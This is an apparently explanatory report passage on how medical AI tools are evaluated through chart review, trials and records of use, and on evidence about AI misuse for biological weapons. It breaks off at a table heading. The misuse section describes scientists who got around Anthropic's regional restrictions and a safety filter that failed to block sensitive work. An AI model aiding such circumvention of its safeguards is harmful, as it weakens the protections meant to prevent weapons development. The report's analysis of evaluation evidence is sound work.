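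The advice itself is part of the explanation. The model made nearly four recommendations per patient, and 53 percent of them would have brought the plan closer to the physician's. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and 58 percent of those brought the plan closer, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the good ones. Participants in the British trial, who had no medical training, had the same trouble choosing among a chatbot's suggestions.

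The physicians were not a perfect standard either. Laboratory tests found 49 cases of anaemia, and the physicians had ordered a test for only four of them, the same number as the health workers without AI, so advice that made a plan less like the physician's could sometimes have been good. The laboratory tests don't have this weakness, but they covered only three conditions and found fewer than 80 cases in total, too few to reveal a modest improvement. Nobody carried out the health workers' plans, so the study could not measure whether patients would have recovered faster.

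### What a chart reviewer cannot see

Only the academic doctors, who judged from written notes, saw a clear gain. This is worrying because researchers often evaluate medical AI by asking doctors to review charts, which is cheap and can be done long after the patient has gone home.

A chart reviewer knows only what somebody wrote down. Suppose a woman comes to the clinic with a painful knee and has also been exhausted for weeks, but the health worker doesn't ask about the exhaustion. The note and the plan cover only the knee, so the reviewer finds nothing wrong. An AI given the same note can improve the plan for the knee, and the reviewer will give it credit for that, but it can't detect the exhaustion. A physician who has talked to the woman will mark down both the original plan and the AI's for missing it. The AI can therefore look helpful to the reviewer and nearly useless to the physician,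 and both may be judging correctly from what they know.

Abaluck and colleagues tested how much missing information mattered by replacing the health worker's description of each patient with the physician's and having the model comment again. Its advice on laboratory tests improved a little, but its advice on drugs did not clearly improve, so better notes would have closed only a small part of the gap.

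Missing information may not be the main reason the academic doctors and the treating physicians disagreed, because the academic doctors saw the physician's notes and the test results, which gave them more to go on than most chart reviewers have. When the researchers read the cases, the disagreement seemed to come from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The AI prompted health workers to deal with it, although the researchers' instructions had called it a low priority unless there were signs of severe heart disease. The academic doctors expected this to bring patients much more benefit than the treating physicians did. The study can't show whether this was because the academic doctors, who had more training, better understood the long-term risks, or because the treating physicians, who had met the patients, doubted that they would keep taking the drugs.

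The comparison also rests on only 59 patients, who are not typical. The researchers picked them because the physician had rated the plan without AI as very harmful or had rated the two plans very differently. In these patients, the physicians found errors 3.6 points less often with AI, and the academic doctors found them 15.8 points less often. By a rough calculation, the difference between those figures is just within what chance could produce. The two groups differed more clearly on which plan was less harmful, and on short-term harm they agreed barely more often than chance would predict. Abaluck and colleagues also had GPT-5 rate the harm in the larger sample, and it found little benefit from AI, so ratings based on the record don't always favour the AI.

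Even with these doubts, a researcher who had asked only the academic doctors would have reported that AI removed a quarter of the faulty plans in these cases. Abaluck and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies of language models supporting care in a live clinic, one of them the Kenyan study *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). Both judged quality by chart review. Chart reviewers can still catch many errors, such as a prescription for a drug that the note says the patient is allergic to. But chart review alone gives weaker evidence that AI improved care. Researchers could strengthen that evidence cheaply by having a second clinician examine a random sample of the patients.

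### AMIE with real patients

Google's chatbot AMIE had already done well in typed conversations with actors. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with 100 adults who had booked urgent appointments at a primary care clinic at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Each patient exchanged typed messages with AMIE up to five days before the appointment. AMIE asked about the problem and offered a list of possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor.

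This study did not fully insulate care from the AI. The patient's doctor received the conversation and the list, and the researchers withheld only AMIE's plans for tests and treatment. Safety depended on a different doctor, who watched every conversation live through a shared screen and had to stop it in any of four situations:

1. The patient seemed likely to harm themselves or someone else.
2. The conversation with the AI was causing the patient significant distress.
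3. The supervising doctor saw a potential for clinical harm.
4. The patient asked to stop.

The researchers paused after the first ten patients to check the transcripts before recruiting more. No supervisor stopped any of the 100 conversations. Supervisors commented on three, once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come.

That is encouraging, but if 3 percent of conversations needed stopping, a run of 100 without a stop would still happen about one time in twenty. The clinic had screened out emergencies, pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints, so AMIE never had to recognise a real emergency. Patients knew that a doctor was watching, which may have changed what they typed. The supervisor also talked to each patient afterwards and could correct mistakes, so the result is little evidence of how safe AMIE would be without a doctor.

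For the 98 patients who kept their appointments, three doctors read the medical record eight weeks later, without seeing AMIE's output, and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included that diagnosis or something very close to it in 90 percent of cases. It was among the first three in 75 percent and at the top in 56 percent.

These figures also depend on chart review. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis, which rested mostly on the judgement of a doctor who might have read AMIE's list first. Doctors who had read the conversation said in 57 percent of their surveys that it had definitely or probably changed what they did. If the list swayed a doctor's diagnosis, AMIE's measured accuracy would be too high. Its accuracy tended to be higher in the untested cases, though these may have been easier. The 46 cases confirmed by a test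 are better evidence, and AMIE's accuracy remained high there.

Eight doctors also compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the patients' own doctors, without being told which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but they rated the plans from the patients' own doctors as more practical and better value. The patients' own doctors had an advantage, since they could read AMIE's conversation and the medical history and examine the patient. With 98 patients, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the two were equally good.

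The study had a single arm, so every patient used AMIE and there was no comparison group. It therefore cannot show whether the conversations led to better diagnoses, shorter visits or fewer unnecessary tests. Two of its senior researchers, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, say in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (2026) that this design supports no quantitative claims about efficacy. The volunteers were also younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients, and they needed a computer because the supervision did not work on a phone.

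Real patients rated AMIE's conversations lower than actors had in earlier studies, even though the version they used was newer. Fewer than half felt that it would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest. Studies with actors could not test whether patients trust AMIE with private information, because someone playing a patient has none to protect.

A controlled version would not have to be much more dangerous. The clinic could let every patient talk to AMIE under supervision and pass the conversation to a randomly chosen half of the doctors. Comparing the two halves would show whether seeing the conversation improves the doctors' diagnoses. It would also show how much AMIE's list influences the diagnosis that researchers later use to grade that list.

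## Trials in live patient care

In a live-care trial, the AI's advice reaches patients, and researchers compare how patients fare with and without it. They can also check whether gains on easier measures lead to better health for patients. One of the clearest checks so far comes from Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Researchers studied the same AI tool there twice, first looking mainly at clinicians' errors and then at patients' recovery.

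Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship. The tool, AI Consult, runs inside the electronic medical record and uses GPT-4o. When an officer finishes a field, such as the diagnosis, the model reviews the notes and returns a coloured signal. Green means no concerns, yellow means there is advice the officer may open, and red means there is a warning the officer must acknowledge before going on. The officer still makes every decision. Officers had used an earlier version, which ran only on request, in about 60 percent of visits.

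### Fewer errors in the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* covers 39,849 visits in 15 clinics. Physicians read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had the tool, and marked the errors they found.

| Kind of error | Reduction with AI | Visits per error avoided |
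|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11 |
| Ordering tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

These figures imply that the physicians found a treatment error in about 57 percent of visits without the tool and 49 percent with it.

The reductions come from March and April, after Penda had begun coaching its staff. In February, clinicians often ignored the red warnings, and treatment errors fell by only 4 percent, which could be chance. Penda then showed each clinician how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to 20 percent in the AI group and stayed at 40 percent in the other group.

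As in other chart reviews, the ratings depend on what clinicians wrote down. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes (about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end of the study), so some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may be better record-keeping. Two physicians rating the same note agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error, though such disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

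Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit. Of those treated with the tool, 3.8 percent said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of those treated without it. The difference was not significant, and Penda got no answer from about 60 percent of patients. Patients' own reports can also mislead. Patients who had received drugs that a physician judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9 percent) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3 percent), perhaps because they had got the drug they wanted.

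The tool also ran for the clinicians without access, but its warnings were hidden from them. One of their patients, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died after the tool had raised several hidden red warnings. The death illustrates the ethical problem with silent evaluation, although the warnings were a weak sign of who was in danger, because four in ten visits in that group ended with one unresolved. An infant in the AI group also died after red warnings, early in the rollout, when the tool did not reliably display them.

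### The randomized trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether patients did better when clinical officers used an AI decision support tool. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics, 52 to work with the tool and 51 without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025. Research assistants who did not know which group a patient was in phoned the patients on days 3 and 14.

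The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned hospital or emergency care, or had a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events, also without knowing which group each patient was in. Even this outcome is partly a proxy, because a wrong prescription may not harm the patient.

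The physicians also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 favours the AI in the first three rows, and one below 1 favours it in the last two.

| Measure | With AI | Without AI | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | | | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Comprehensive notes | | | 1.68 (1.24 to 2.27) |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | | | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |
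| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% | 2.0% | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Hospital admission or death | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |

The notes clearly improved, but treatment failure did not change significantly. This may be partly because officers could copy the tool's suggestions straight into the record, which improves a note without necessarily changing the patient's treatment. When Agweyu and colleagues looked at particular decisions, they found no significant gains. Among 315 patients with a fever, 42 percent received correct antibiotic treatment with the tool and 46 percent without it. The tool did change some prescribing, as spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run.

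Like the health workers in Nigeria, officers left much good advice unused. The physicians reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92 percent of them mostly or fully safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20 percent of cases, partly in 57 percent and not at all in 23 percent, and the physicians considered 72 percent of these choices unjustified. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so it measured the effect under ordinary conditions, probably with less coaching than in the earlier study.

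### How the raw and adjusted results can disagree

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the AI tool and 94 of 4,654 without it, so the raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI. After adjustment, the odds of failure were about a quarter lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77).

The results point in opposite directions because the two groups' patients were spread differently across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 patients and officers without it saw 401. At the Pipeline clinic, officers with the tool saw 90 and officers without it saw 585. If failure is more common at some clinics because their patients are sicker or poorer, the group with more patients there can have more failures even if its care is better.

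An invented example with two clinics shows the effect:

| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) |

Failure is less common with AI at each clinic but more common overall, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Agweyu and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for differences between clinics and between officers.

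The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it depends on the statistical model, and some clinics contributed little to the comparison. At Kawangware, officers without the tool saw only 24 patients, while officers with it saw 329. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the AI, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

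Random assignment usually prevents such imbalances, but here the researchers randomized only 103 officers, who each saw about 90 patients. With so few officers, chance can easily put more of one group in certain clinics. Randomizing individual patients would have caused a worse problem, since an officer who had the tool for one patient would remember its advice when treating the next.

A trial that assigns whole groups of patients is called cluster-randomized, and it provides less information than its number of patients suggests. An officer who tends to miss pneumonia will miss it in several patients, so their outcomes are not independent. Researchers allow for this with the design effect:

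design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of patients per officer and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of patients who share an officer. Agweyu and colleagues assumed a design effect of 1.5, which with 90 patients per officer implies a ρ of only about 0.006. Even with this small correlation, the 9,347 patients they analysed provided only as much information as about 6,200 independent ones.

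### Why the result does not show that the tool is useless

The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the tool might have had any effect from cutting the odds of failure by 45 percent to raising them by 8 percent. Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range of 13 fewer to one more. They had planned the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2 percent to 1 percent. A benefit that large is unlikely given the data, but a smaller one remains quite possible.

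Several features of the trial could have hidden a benefit. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up without much treatment, so better reasoning may barely change what happens to them. Officers in the two groups worked in the same clinics and could share ideas. The trial also began four days after the earlier study ended, so officers who had used the tool in the spring and then worked without it may have kept good habits. Clinicians in the earlier study seemed to learn from the tool, as the share of their visits in which its first response included a red warning fell from 45 to 35 percent.

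Agweyu and colleagues considered extending the trial to measure serious events such as hospital admission and death. Two independent academics calculated that detecting modest differences in these rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided against the extension because of the cost and logistics. At the pace of the original trial, enrolling 100,000 patients would have taken nearly two and a half years, and by then few people would still have been interested in results for GPT-4o.

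The small number of serious events also limits what the trial can show about safety. The researchers attributed no serious event to the tool, but by a standard rule of thumb, an event that never occurs among 4,693 patients could still have a true rate as high as about 1 in 1,600. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in their summary but warn later in the paper that the lack of a difference is not evidence of equal safety.

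### The Swedish mammography trial

The Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening, MASAI, was more than ten times as large. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its main results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each X-ray. In the other group, an AI system assigned each X-ray to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

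The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. They are a sign of what the screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, 12 percent fewer, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18.

Gommers and colleagues ran a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. It was not designed to prove that AI reduces interval cancers. They had decided beforehand to accept AI if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20 percent, and the upper limit of 18 percent just met that condition. This was a reasonable test because AI also saves work. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports a 44 percent reduction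 in radiologists' reading.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that the screening caught, was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without it, a significant difference. The share of healthy women who received a clear result was 98.5 percent in both groups. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. According to the same review, the AI group had 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women and the control group 5.0, which gives:

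With AI: 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%

Without AI: 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) = 74.0%

The second result differs slightly from the published one because of rounding. Most of the gain in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening. The AI group had 1.4 more of these per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. The remaining 1.2 per 1,000 would not have become interval cancers. Some would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them early might save lives. Others might never have caused harm. Detecting those is overdiagnosis, which leads to unnecessary treatment but raises sensitivity just as useful detection does.

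*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), a position paper by an expert panel, argues that detecting the extra cancers is mostly a real benefit, because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. In support of this, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for non-invasive ones. The AI group also had fewer of the more worrying interval cancers, such as those larger than two centimetres (38 against 48), though the numbers are too small to rule out chance.

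Sensitivity and the interval cancer rate are both surrogates for deaths from breast cancer. The link has some support, because mammography is the only screening test that has been shown to reduce deaths from the disease, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, a paper on AI in breast imaging. But that evidence concerns screening as a whole, and the extra cancers that radiologists find with AI may differ from those they find without it. Experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* say only that mortality might fall, and they note that the trial did not evaluate long-term outcomes.

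### The price of a rare outcome

No ethical rule prevented the researchers in Kenya from counting hospital admissions or those in Sweden from counting deaths. The difficulty was the number of people and years they would have needed. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in an event's rate from p₁ to p₂ at a significance level of 0.05, the usual formula for the number of people per arm is:

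n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The table is based on the control-group rates from the two Penda studies and the Swedish trial, and on the assumption that AI cuts each rate by a quarter.

| Outcome | Rate without AI | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment error in the notes, Penda | about 57% | 190 |
| Treatment failure within 14 days, Penda | 2.0% | 10,800 |
| Hospital admission or death, Penda | 0.37% | 60,000 |
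| Interval cancer, Sweden | 0.176% | 125,000 |

Clustering would raise the Penda figures by about half. When an event is rare, a trial needs twice as many people if the event is half as common, and roughly four times as many if the AI's effect is half as large. To confirm the 12 percent fall in interval cancers seen in Sweden, researchers would need about 1.2 million women in total. They therefore have a strong incentive to measure proxies, which show an effect in samples hundreds of times smaller.

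Researchers can measure patient outcomes more easily when patients are likely to get worse. BMJ Group's *AI-guided stroke system cut new vascular events by 27%* (2026) describes a randomized trial of 21,603 stroke patients in 77 Chinese hospitals, in which an AI system analysed brain scans and recommended treatments to doctors. Over 12 months, patients in the AI group had 27 percent fewer new strokes, heart attacks and related deaths. This is much stronger evidence of benefit than better clinical notes, though the overall result does not show whether the scan analysis, the treatment advice or both helped.

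An earlier trial of 15,965 hospital patients, *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), had already used death as its main outcome. The AI read tracings of the heart's electrical activity and warned physicians about patients at high risk of dying. In *When medical AI is lifesaving*, the cardiologist Eric Topol calls the resulting fall in deaths a milestone, because previous randomized trials had shown only better detection or accuracy. Doctors often responded to a warning by moving the patient to intensive care, but exactly why the warnings reduced deaths is unclear.

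Both systems dealt with one kind of seriously ill patient and prompted doctors to take particular steps. AI Consult, by contrast, commented on everything from skin rashes to chest infections. Agweyu and colleagues say nobody has settled which outcome to use for such a general tool. A result for one disease would miss most of the tool's effects, and an outcome that covers all patients barely changes. Trials of language models in intensive care, where death is common, could partly avoid this problem. One such trial, registered on MedPath, lists death within 90 days among its secondary outcomes.

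Some researchers use a proxy even when studying severe illness. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and Quintero, 2026) reports a randomized trial on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The trial tested whether faster feedback from a language model improved performance on a US government measure of how well hospitals follow the recommended steps of care.

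### The US nationwide study

The next large test of a chatbot that talks to patients is a US study by Google and Included Health, a company that provides medical care online. Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced it on 3 February in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. The researchers planned to recruit consenting patients nationwide and compare AI with standard clinical practice in a randomized trial. The study would follow Google's work with AMIE, including the Boston study, which had no control group.

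In February, Google still needed an ethics board's approval for the study. *New research shows how AMIE, our medical AI, could help manage health* (Schaekermann, 2026) reported on 17 June that the study had launched, so the ethics review delayed it by at most four and a half months. Google does not appear to have published results yet.

The announcement gave neither the number of patients nor the main outcome. Patients who seek care online probably have mostly minor complaints, like many of Penda's, so a study that counts hospital admissions would need a very large number of patients. If the researchers use doctors' ratings of the conversations instead, they could finish much sooner, but they would not know whether patients recovered better.

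## Incidents and records of use

Hospitals may use an AI system for years after a trial ends, on far more patients than any trial could enrol, so rare harms to patients are most likely to show up in records of ordinary use. Because attackers work outside any study, a real attack could appear only in such records. These records are at the top of the ladder of evidence because the target outcome itself can appear in them. But they have no assigned control group, so they rarely show what would have happened without the AI.

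### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Epic, a US medical records software company, built an alarm that estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Hospitals often switch on such tools without first checking them on their own patients, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026).

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the alarm's predictions with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays, 7 percent of which involved sepsis. According to the review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, the alarm caught 33 percent of the sepsis cases, and 12 percent of its warnings were correct. For every 1,000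 stays, the alarm caught about 23 sepsis cases, missed about 47, and went off in about 170 stays without sepsis.

Epic's sepsis prediction tool was far less accurate than earlier reports had suggested. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside studies of five Epic tools, including those that predict unplanned readmission and missed appointments, and found them less accurate than Epic's own figures indicated. Their accuracy also varied a great deal from place to place.

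A hospital would have struggled to learn from individual incident reports that its alarm was missing sepsis cases. If the alarm stays quiet and a patient develops sepsis, staff see a patient with sepsis, as they would in a hospital with no alarm. The misses became obvious only when researchers counted them over thousands of stays. The hospitals could have done the same count in a silent evaluation, before any nurse saw a warning.

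Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The first version used the same fixed weights everywhere. Epic's software trains the second version on each hospital's own patients and uses a definition of sepsis from an international panel of experts. The 2026 validation covered 227,091 hospital stays at four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. These results are not strictly comparable with the first version's, because the hospitals and the definition of sepsis differ, but the gap is large enough that most of it is probably real improvement.

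The new version still gives many false alarms, and its accuracy varies between institutions. The researchers advise each hospital to validate it locally and find ways to silence some alerts. An Epic spokesperson told the reporter Anuja Vaidya that the pooled studies had mostly tested first-generation models, and that Epic already advises customers to validate its tools locally. That is a fair point about the current product, but nearly five years passed between the first large outside check of the old alarm and the four-system check of its replacement.

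Neither check shows whether the alarm saves lives, because both compare predictions with diagnoses. Monitoring a visible alarm can also make the tool look less accurate as it prevents more cases, because a warning that leads a doctor to prevent sepsis is recorded as a false alarm. A hospital could avoid this by hiding the alarm for a small random share of patients, but that raises the same ethical problem as a silent evaluation.

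### What AI companies see

A hospital can look up what happened to its patients, whereas an AI company worried about biological weapons can read what users asked but cannot see what they did afterwards.

*Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) describes a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons in the summer of 2025. OpenAI said most of the questions were about poisons. According to the newspaper's sources, experts who later reviewed the conversations judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. The company says it refers cases to the police when it considers them credible dangers.

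Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. All the users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm. The same research could also lead to vaccines, treatments or painkillers. The users had got around Anthropic's regional restrictions, and the company banned their accounts.

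The amount of help Claude gave varied. In one case, Anthropic's safety filter kept a researcher from using the stronger models for the sensitive work, and the company estimates that the weaker ones gave mostly clerical help. In another, a newer model drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, and the filter did not block it. In two more, the filter largely did not hinder the work, because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons, not to stop specialists from studying new compounds. A tally of blocked requests would therefore have missed three of the five cases.

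Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states. It found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable potential for misuse. It concluded that the cases were not evidence of an imminent biological threat made worse by Claude. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* notes that the company did not name the researchers or their institutions, because naming them could expose them to harm. That is a sensible reason, but without the names outsiders have to take the company's reading of the cases on trust.

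### What the counts leave out

A count of suspicious requests is a poor measure of how many people intend harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten million people ask a chatbot about biology in a month and 100 of them want to hurt someone. A filter that flags 90 of those 100 and one in a thousand of everyone else would flag about 10,090 people, fewer than 1 percent of whom want to hurt anyone. The count would roughly double if the company had twice as many innocent users, or if the filter flagged innocent users at twice the rate, even if no more people intended harm.

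Dangerous users may also be the hardest to flag. Anthropic notes that people who openly state a harmful aim are often unsophisticated, while skilled ones can disguise their work as ordinary research.

A conversation also does not show whether the user could carry out the work. In the Active Site trial, many novices got as far as requesting materials but failed in the laboratory. Most of Anthropic's users were better placed to succeed, since several worked in research institutions, but the company still had to infer from their documents how far the projects had gone.

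The hardest thing to establish is what the users would have done without AI. A company's records cover only people who used its system, and they don't usually include the result of the work. Anthropic based its estimate that its weaker models gave limited help partly on its staff's reading of the conversations and partly on what they already believed those models could do. Those beliefs come largely from tests, so the estimate is not an independent check on the tests.

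Each company also sees only part of the activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that misuse is seldom limited to one platform and that the same people may use several AI models. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer leaves no record with any company.

The disclosures give evidence about who tries to use AI models, which no laboratory trial can provide. They show that scientists with access to real laboratories want American models enough to hide their locations. The disclosures are much weaker evidence about attackers, because none of Anthropic's five cases involved a known plan to attack anyone.

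### No AI-enabled attack on the public record

Nobody has publicly documented a biological attack carried out with the help of AI. Peter Bergen's September 2026 history of terrorists' attempts to obtain weapons of mass destruction, written for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes none. Governments may know of attempts they have not disclosed.

Terrorists do use AI for other purposes. Bergen cites interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian militant group Boko Haram, who had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. Pearl mentions a report that members of the group asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping, then used the motorcycles in an attack. He adds that a good book on the subject would probably have helped them as much.

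The closest case in biology comes from India, where police in Gujarat arrested a doctor in November 2025 and accused him of trying to produce a toxin for the Islamic State. An investigator said the doctor had used ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches for guidance, according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) cites an assessment that he had not isolated the toxin when police stopped him.

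The chatbot's contribution is hard to determine because the suspect had medical training and also used ordinary search engines. Alexe cites a count of more than 40 plots and incidents involving the same toxin since the late 1970s, and chatbots were not available for most of that period. The plot is evidence that a would-be attacker will consult a chatbot, but it provides little evidence about uplift.

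### How long attribution takes

Two older attacks give an idea of how slowly investigators might establish AI's part in a future one.

In the summer of 1993, people living near the Tokyo headquarters of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, complained of a foul smell and a mist coming from the roof. Officials collected and refrigerated a fluid sample, but nobody tested it for microbes. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* (Takahashi, Keim and colleagues, 2004) reports that the incident was largely forgotten until the group attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in March 1995. The public learned in May 1996 that the mist had been an attempt to start an anthrax epidemic. Scientists did not get permission to test the sample until November 1999. A survey of 39 local medical facilities that year found no anthrax cases.

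If the group had not gone on to attack the subway, the attempt might never have been discovered. Other failed attempts may have gone unnoticed, so a list of known attacks can't show how often people try.

The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and sickened 17 others. According to the Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), investigators interviewed more than 10,000 witnesses on six continents, collected 5,730 environmental samples and spent time on a suspect whom they later cleared. After seven years the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a government microbiologist, was responsible. According to CIDRAP News' *NRC* (2011), he killed himself as the bureau was preparing charges, so no court tested the case against him.

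The department closed the investigation in 2010. A year later, a National Academies committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from (*Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings*, 2011). The committee took no position on Ivins's guilt.

After an attack today, investigators would have to do all this work before they could ask what AI had contributed. To find out, they would need at least the attacker's conversations with the model, which exist only if a company kept them. Anthropic now argues that companies should offer their most advanced biological capabilities only if they retain some data, so that they can detect misuse.

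### Too few cases to settle the argument

With so few attacks to study, people can draw opposite lessons from history. Bergen notes that Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and hundreds of millions of dollars, yet its nerve gas killed 13 people in a crowded subway. He takes this as a sign that the barriers used to be high, though he expects AI to lower them. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that hands-on skill is less of an obstacle than people think, citing a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb.

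Both cases provide limited evidence. One man succeeded in making explosives, but his case doesn't show how many others would have failed, and it didn't involve biology. Aum Shinrikyo's poor results show that money and degrees don't guarantee success, but a better-organised group might have had different results.

GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* tries to turn the results of capability tests into estimates of risk by combining historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events. Its assumptions are explicit, which makes them easier to criticise than an anecdote, but with so few cases the estimates depend heavily on expert judgement. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70 percent of whom thought AI meaningfully increases the risk of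 biological weapons or will do so within two or three years.

The lack of AI-enabled attacks in the four years since ChatGPT came out is weak evidence that they are unlikely. By the rule of three, a rule of thumb for events that have not yet happened, this record is compatible with a true rate as high as three attacks every four years.

### Correcting a proxy after the fact

Sepsis is common enough that Wong and colleagues could show that Epic's sepsis alarm worked badly. The hospital stays they studied included thousands of cases, each with a prediction to check. Each hour's delay in treating sepsis is associated with a 4 percent rise in mortality, so patients may have been harmed if staff relied on the alarm and it failed to go off. But doctors could still diagnose sepsis themselves, any hospital could switch the alarm off, and Epic could replace it.

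For biological attacks, such a correction would take far too long. Suppose there is one attack every ten years on average without AI, and AI doubles the rate. Researchers comparing the number of attacks with the old rate would need about 90 years of records for an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at a one-sided significance level of 0.05. Over that time, they would expect 18 attacks instead of nine. They could detect a larger effect sooner, but only because attacks would be more frequent.

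OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* says it is not acceptable to "wait and see" whether a biological event occurs before deciding how strong the safeguards should be. The company is right, because evaluators are using the proxy to prevent the same event that would show them how to correct it.

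## Checking cheap tests against costly ones

Evaluators can check a biology question set against a laboratory trial, and a medical test against patients' health. If a cheap test reliably predicted the results of a costly study, they could run the cheap test on every new model and pay for the costly study only occasionally. Several teams have measured AI with both a cheaper and a costlier test, and the results are mostly discouraging.

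### What existing comparisons show

| Cheaper measure | Costlier measure | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
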